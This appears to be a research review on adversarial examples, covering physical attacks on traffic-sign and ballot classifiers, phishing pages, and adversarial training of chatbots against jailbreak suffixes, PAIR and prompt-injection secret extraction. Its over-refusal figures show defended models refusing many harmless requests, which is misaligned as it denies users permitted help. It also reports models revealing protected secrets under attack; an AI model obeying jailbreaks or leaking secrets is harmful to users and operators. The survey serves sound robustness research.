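A fair re-test of a defence stays within the perturbation budget that the defence is claimed to resist. Real attackers have no reason to observe this limit and can, for example, put a bag over a stop sign to make a car miss it.

### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. They classify attackers by what each one has to preserve:

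| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | none found |
| The content of a given original | streaming a pay-per-view match past a copyright filter |
| An ordinary appearance | a disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| A message or function | image spam, malware |
| Nothing | unlocking a stolen phone |

Most of these attackers can make large changes. People watching a pirated boxing match want the attack to succeed, so they tolerate cropping or a recording of a television screen. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a perturbation against. Even for stop signs, the usual example in papers on defences, knocking the sign over is easier than computing a subtle pattern and works every time.

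An attacker may not need to perturb inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs make this attack easier.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others on this point. In Goodfellow's view, security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The cost in clean accuracy should then be weighed against how often attacks occur. If a share s of inputs are attacks, a defended model is more accurate overall when

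s · (gain in robust accuracy) > (1 − s) · (loss of clean accuracy)

In Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiment, training against perturbations of 8/255 raised accuracy by 43.1 points under attacks of that size and lowered it by 11.0 points on clean images. The defended network is therefore more accurate overall when attacks make up more than about 20% of inputs. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are.

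The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that small-norm robustness is a clear test that any robust model must pass. Carlini and colleagues make this argument and add that searching for the worst case can reveal rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) call small-norm robustness a minimal requirement for security-critical uses and argue that nobody can formally define when two inputs mean the same thing to a person.

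A model that passes a test on small changes may still fail on larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust model to 0% by altering only the background pixels around MNIST digits, which left the digits readable. Drawing a line across a digit at a random angle also made the model misclassify it, after a median of six tries.

Whether a model must pass the test depends on how much control the attacker has over the input. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel, and so can use small perturbations, but someone who puts up a poster lacks that control because the camera and the weather also affect the picture. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the small-norm attacker is limited to smaller changes than a real attacker but has more control over the input.

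### How a perturbation survives the camera

A pattern computed for one exact picture often stops working when the angle, distance or light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which later tests of randomised purifiers borrowed, to solve this problem. EOT optimises one pattern for many views at once:

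maximise E[log P(y′ | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here y′ is the label the attacker wants, t is a randomly drawn change of view, d measures the difference in colour, and λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. At each step, the attacker draws new views and averages their gradients. For a solid object, x is the colouring of its surface and t produces a picture of the object from a random position.

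Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial colourings and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. An undefended ImageNet classifier labelled the turtle a rifle, the chosen target, in 82 photographs and gave another wrong answer in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso, also the target, in 59 and gave another wrong answer in 31. It classified the unaltered prints correctly every time. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which an outsider attacking a commercial product would normally lack.

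A pattern that must work under more conditions generally needs a larger perturbation. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which imitates natural damage on traffic signs, found that heavier damage fooled classifiers more often but made the signs look less like the originals. The paper set the maximum damage at the level that gave about 98% attack success and used no fixed limit on what people would notice.

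Changes to ballots have to stay hidden, since a voter might report a bubble that looks already marked. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to blank bubbles so that a classifier reads them as filled. Six election-security experts chose the noise levels they considered imperceptible. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the attacked images before and after printing and scanning. None of the models is in use in US elections.

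| Model | L∞, file | L∞, printed | L2, file | L2, printed | L1, file | L1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 50.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 50.0 | 70.8 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 97.1 |
| CaiT (transformer) | 50.0 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Half the images showed blank bubbles, and an accuracy of 50% usually meant that the model read all of those as filled. ResNet-20 failed on every attacked file but withstood nearly all the printed versions, so a model that fails a small-norm test may still withstand a physical attack. A network that removed printing noise from the scans before classification may explain part of the recovery. The attacks were also standard ones, and one optimised for the printer and scanner might do better. L1 attacks were no better than L2 attacks on any of the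 files, but after printing they were the most effective against three of the four models.

### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. This result does not establish whether other systems share the weakness.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use stickers to stop a car from detecting a sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each sticker pattern against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They drove each car past the signs three times per pattern. Two cars recognised STOP signs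 and three recognised 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 2, STOP sign | All other cars and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 3 runs with the Faster R-CNN pattern, 0 of 3 with the YOLOv5 pattern | no success |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 runs with the YOLOv5 pattern, 0 of 3 with the Faster R-CNN pattern | no success |
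| FTE | 89.8% | no success | no success |

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates did not predict which attack would work, since the attack with the highest published rate never succeeded. No attack hid the speed-limit sign, even on car 2.

Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it needs to work only once. If a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works on each with probability q, the success rates are

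hiding: qⁿ

appearing: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose hiding an object requires fooling the detector in all of five frames, while making one appear requires fooling it in only one. If each frame has an independent 50% chance of success, hiding works 3% of the time and appearing 97%. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so the real gap is probably smaller, but Wang and colleagues still found a large one when they tested printed attacks on public detectors. With full access to the detector, SIB hid a STOP sign 87.1% of the time on average over the approach, but only 45.1% of the time when they accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections. RP2's hiding rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%. With memory included, SIB's appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time.

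However, memory cannot explain the differences between the cars. Car 2 was the only one that any attack fooled, even though it remembered signs, and car 1 resisted every attack without remembering them. The cars may differ in their networks, cameras or training data, but their software is closed.

All the study's runs took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and the team had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original code was public. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. The failed attacks do not show that the cars' networks are robust, because an attacker with access to the software, or with a better substitute for it, might find patterns that work.

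### What attackers have done

Phishing pages provide better evidence of attackers' habits, because criminals build them to get past real detectors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes pages that bypassed a security company's detector with blurry logos or added background patterns. The detector missed more than 9,000 phishing pages in one month, some of them with changes that most people would notice. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) describes a real phishing page on which the attacker wrote Facebook's logo in capitals and a different font. Removing the logo defeats detectors that rely on it to identify the brand.

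None of this requires gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that finding for network intrusion and notes that outsiders normally can't see a deployed model's gradients. But attackers rarely publish their methods, and an altered file may not reveal how the attacker found the alteration. Subtle changes also have some value to attackers because conspicuous noise makes discovery more likely, as *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) points out.

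Public records contain few clear cases of malicious adversarial attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against production systems, so it was unclear who would do the same with malicious intent.

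The physical cases reported in 2026 are also demonstrations. In August, the security specialist Bill Swearingen showed a Toyota Yaris at the Def Con conference with a printed wrap meant to confuse surveillance cameras. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Swearingen says that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms and therefore also work on commercial products, including Flock's licence-plate cameras. The car tests by Wang and colleagues show why that conclusion needs separate evidence. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the project tested 31 million patterns and found significant gaps between simulation and real use. A fair test would also need an unwrapped car for comparison, since one Californian town reported Flock cameras that read only 29% of plates correctly.

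Some systems also follow written instructions in view of the camera, so an attacker doesn't need a hidden pattern. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that signs with misleading text misdirected a driving model in 81.8% of tests.

### Defences outside the classifier

An attacker who can print a small sticker can usually print one larger than a masking defence assumes. A poster can cover a whole sign, and masking the poster then leaves no part of the sign visible to the classifier.

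Additional sensors help when the attacker's change affects only one of them. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a phone that checks a depth map of the user's face as well as a picture, so a printed photograph is not enough to fool it. People have nevertheless fooled that system. Depth is less useful for traffic signs, because a sticker changes what the sign shows but hardly affects its shape.

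Combining detections over time can protect against one kind of attack at the expense of another. If a car remembers every sign it detects, an attacker has more trouble hiding a real sign but needs only one false detection to make a fake one appear. The car could instead require detections at three of five moments. If an attacker had a 50% chance of fooling it at each moment, attacks that hide signs and attacks that make fake ones appear would then both succeed half the time. The better rule depends on whether missing a sign or detecting a false one is more dangerous.

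Human review works as a defence when there is time for it. A driver who disguises a number plate gains little if a person checks the photograph, and officials can count paper ballots by hand, but nobody can review each frame from a moving car's camera. Human review also offers less protection against phishing, because the person looking at the page is the intended victim.

Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people to judge web pages, after telling them that the study was about phishing. Phishing pages with an added background image, extra pictures at the bottom or a visible password deceived people about as often as unaltered ones. Added typos made people more suspicious, even though they change far fewer pixels than a new background, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether people will notice it. The real phishing pages that had bypassed the commercial detector were easier to recognise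 than unaltered ones, so people can catch some of what a detector misses.

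## Experiments on language and vision-language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way the colours in an image can. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) notes that this makes text hard to perturb. The same property also weakens the link between the size of an edit and the change in meaning. Adding "not" to a film review reverses its verdict, while adding three pages of irrelevant text before a request can leave the request unchanged.

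### Measures of size for text

The simplest measure is the number of edits, which works like L0. It counts changing "good" to "great" the same as changing "good" to "bad".

Limiting word-embedding distance is meant to keep word substitutions from changing a text's meaning. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings. A limit on the distance between the old word and the new one therefore favours near-synonyms. But opposites also appear in similar contexts, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

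A third measure is the length of added text. The attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends up to a set number of tokens. Even a limit of 20 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ possible additions with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

For chatbots, the perturbation may not need to preserve meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that an attack on a chatbot's refusals succeeds whenever the model produces harmful content, whatever the prompt. Sensible perturbation budgets for images are limited by the size at which the correct label changes, but that limit doesn't apply to these attacks.

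### Word substitutions at six thresholds

Hou and Liu repeated their image experiment on text. They trained copies of BERT, a language model often used for classification, on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The attack, TextFooler, replaces words with similar ones, and the threshold limits how much the embeddings of a word and its replacement can differ. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

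| Training threshold | No attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 | 82.5 | 39.3 | 16.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 45.9 | 19.4 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 47.9 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| 0.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 48.3 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| 0.9 | 93.1 | 83.9 | 50.2 | 33.9 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Training against weak attacks gave much less protection against strong attacks than it had on images. When attacked at 0.9, the model trained at 0.1 scored 7.0%, slightly below the model with no adversarial training, while the model trained at 0.9 scored 23.3%. On CIFAR-10, training at an eighth of the test budget had given almost half the accuracy of training at the full budget.

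Training at 0.9 also lowered accuracy on unaltered articles by only 1.1 points, compared with 11 points for the strongest training on CIFAR-10. Of the six models, the one trained at 0.9 gave the best result at every threshold from 0.3 upwards. That makes choosing among them easier for someone who doesn't know the attacker's threshold than it was on pictures, where the best model for a given budget was usually the one trained at that budget. The threat-conditional network beat all six only at 0.3.

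The comparison with images is only rough, because equal steps in the threshold have very different effects. Every model lost at least 33 points between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, but none lost more than one point between 0.7 and 0.9, probably because the attack rarely needed a more distant word by then. The original labels may also no longer be correct for some articles altered at the highest thresholds.

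### Training on short additions and testing on long ones

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured perturbation size as the number of tokens in an adversarial suffix, a string found by gradient-guided search and added to the end of a harmful request. They trained five chatbots to refuse such requests. The training suffixes had 5 to 50 tokens and the test suffixes had 5 to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attacks' success rate by at least 30% at every test length.

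They also proved a bound for a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M_train altered examples in training and M_test in the test. The part of the error bound that depends on these lengths is of the order of

N² · M_test² / M_train⁴

where N is the number of unaltered examples. Doubling the training length therefore compensates for a fourfold increase in the test length.

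In the five chatbots, success rates for the attack used in training rose with √M_test / M_train, with correlations above 0.7. This is limited support for the square root specifically, since many other ratios that rise with the test length and fall with the training length would also correlate with success.

Training on longer suffixes did not keep improving protection against a different type of attack. PAIR, which rewrites the request instead of adding a suffix, succeeded on 84% of requests to the chatbot Vicuna-7B before adversarial training. Its success rate fell to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

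### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

Searching for suffixes during training is slow. R2D2, an early method that does so, needs 2,570 passes through the network for each attacked prompt. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, need only 20, because they perturb the embeddings instead of the tokens. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of token i, the attacked prompt is

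E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

The perturbation is now continuous and bounded, as it is for pictures, so a few gradient steps can find a damaging one. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 0.05 to 0.3 of the average size of an embedding. The attack looks for the δ that makes a harmful answer ŷ most likely, and training then minimises (leaving out the weights)

−log P(y | x + δ) + log P(ŷ | x + δ) − log P(yᵤ | xᵤ)

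where y is a refusal and yᵤ is a useful answer to an ordinary request xᵤ. The last term is there because a model could otherwise do well by refusing everything. They call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT).

CAT shifts token embeddings to points that generally match no token, so an attacker can't type these perturbations. A real attacker has to use tokens but can add new ones, which CAT never does. Overlap between the perturbation sets therefore can't explain the transfer to suffixes, though it explained much of the transfer from L2 to L1.

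Transfer still occurred. The table gives the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, before and after CAT, and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces readable prompts.

| Model | Suffix search | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
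| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

Protection against suffixes was strong on all four models, but PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral-7B. The gains seem to come from the perturbations, because when Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma with a related method but without the perturbations, the suffix search's success rate fell by only 2.5 points.

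The increase in refusals varied widely. Phi-3-mini stopped answering about a third of the harmless requests. Zephyr-7B, another chatbot, refused none of 5,700 multiple-choice questions before CAT and 217 after it, while the R2D2 version refused 308. Standard benchmarks can miss these refusals because they usually test a model without chat formatting.

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a model's hidden layers, which represent text more abstractly. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) perturbs four layers, each within its own L2 limit, choosing perturbations that favour a harmful answer. On Llama-3-8B, combining this with embedding-space training lowered the highest success rate among six attacks from 48.8% to 6.8%, while training on refusals without perturbations lowered it to 14.3%.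 The adversarially trained model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests.

### Re-tests with more attacks

*MixAT* (2025) reports the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks succeeds, a counterpart of union accuracy. Its defence combines two perturbations in training by paraphrasing each request and then perturbing the paraphrase's embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, the share was 25.0% with this defence, compared with 37.5% for training on the two perturbations separately. Adding some suffixes to the training lowered it to 15.0%.

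Hu and colleagues re-tested the same methods in 2026 with a different set of 100 requests. They used an attack in which a separate generative model writes the prompts, and none of the older defences had trained on it. The table shows success rates on Llama-3-8B, in per cent.

| Training | Any of seven attacks, *MixAT* | Strongest of four familiar attacks, Hu and colleagues | New attack, Hu and colleagues |
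|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 99 | 98 |
| CAT | 82.5 | 13 | 88 |
| Latent | 40.0 (released model), 67.5 (retrained) | 15 | 94 |
| *MixAT* with suffixes | 15.0 | 4 | 77 |
| Distributional (Hu and colleagues) | not tested | 8 | 32 |

The older defences appear to work very well against the four familiar attacks, but the new attack succeeded against them on at least 77% of requests. The two studies used different requests and automatic judges, but that can't explain the gap between the last two columns, which come from the same test.

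Distributional training, Hu and colleagues' own method, perturbs the embeddings of prompts from a generative model. They drop the limit ε and restrict only the number of attack steps. The result of 32% is much better than the others, but it is poor evidence of how the method handles unseen attacks, because the training prompts came from the same generator as the "new" attack. When the model was trained on those prompts without perturbing the embeddings, a familiar attack still succeeded 88% of the time, so each part of the method addressed a weakness that the other did not.

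Over-refusal also looks worse in the re-tests. *MixAT* measured it with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests. Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of them before adversarial training, 48.4% after CAT and 47.6% after the *MixAT* training with suffixes. The released latent model answered 63.6%. Much of the robustness in these experiments therefore comes with a tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

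*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight in training to the requests on which attacks do the most damage. When Llama-3-8B was trained with one version of CAT that included this change, four attacks had an average success rate of 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless questions. Another version was about as useful as ordinary CAT and lowered the average attack success rate from 6.25% to 4.5%. The four attacks did not include the one that broke CAT in Hu and colleagues' test.

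### Robust image encoders

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns the picture into numbers that a language model processes along with the text. The input picture is still a grid of colour values, so the usual L∞ budgets apply.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes only the encoder, without labels, at perturbation sizes of 2/255 or 4/255, and leaves the language model unchanged. Only the encoders trained at 4/255 fully resisted small perturbations designed to produce a particular output. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) trained its Sim-CLIP+ encoders at the same two sizes and used the 4/255 version in its tests.

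*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested encoders on perturbations larger than the 4/255 used in their training. Each cell gives the scores on two tasks. FARE is the encoder from *Robust CLIP*, and the last row shows a larger encoder adversarially trained on far more data.

| Image encoder | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 75.7 / 38.8 | 34.7 / 7.1 | 34.8 / 6.7 | 33.8 / 5.9 |
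| FARE | 66.7 / 42.6 | 44.7 / 28.1 | 42.5 / 24.3 | 39.7 / 19.8 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.1 / 42.5 | 45.9 / 32.6 | 40.7 / 27.3 | 36.1 / 19.4 |
| *Robust-LLaVA*, large encoder | 68.0 / 37.8 | 59.9 / 31.7 | 52.1 / 28.1 | 41.3 / 21.0 |

Robust encoders are fairly measured by their advantage over undefended CLIP, since undefended CLIP still scores about 34 on the first task under attack, perhaps because a language model can guess some answers without the picture. At twice the perturbation size used in training, the robust encoders kept between 39% and 79% of the advantage they had at 4/255. Adversarially trained classifiers showed the same gradual decline on CIFAR-10.

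An attacker can reach the language model through just one vulnerable encoder. Placing undefended CLIP beside the large encoder restored the first score to 76.3 on clean pictures but cut it to 32.6 at a perturbation size of 4/255, slightly below the score for CLIP alone.

Results for captioning are similar. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the captioning score with one encoder fell from 100.3 on clean images to 9.6 at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 5.1 at 8/255. With another encoder, it fell from 87.6 to 55.0 and 39.0 at the same sizes.

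Weak attacks can make an undefended encoder look robust. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024), a model with standard CLIP kept 77% of its captioning score under PGD at 4/255, and the score collapsed only at 16/255, from 90.0 to 10.3. In the same paper, CLIP did better than SigLIP, another encoder, at 4/255 and worse at 8/255 and 16/255, though stronger attacks might change that order.

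Robust image encoders offer no obvious protection against text attacks, because a typed prompt reaches the language model without passing through the encoder, and *Robust CLIP* leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Protection against these attacks has to come from the language model or from checks around it.

### Large adaptive evaluations

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published language-model defences, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Three of the 12 relied on training against known attacks. Two others, which relied on carefully arranged prompts, let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

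They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario they faced. For image classifiers, gradient attacks that need little compute find adversarial examples better than people do, so a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is useful. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people routinely do better. Passing an automated test is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than passing AutoAttack is for an image classifier.

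*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. An attacking system that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets that the model had been told to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret.

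The only successful defence was a filter in separate software that checked each response before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Filtering secrets is easier than most filtering because the defender knows exactly what to look for. Harmful advice has no fixed wording to match, so the result may not extend to it.
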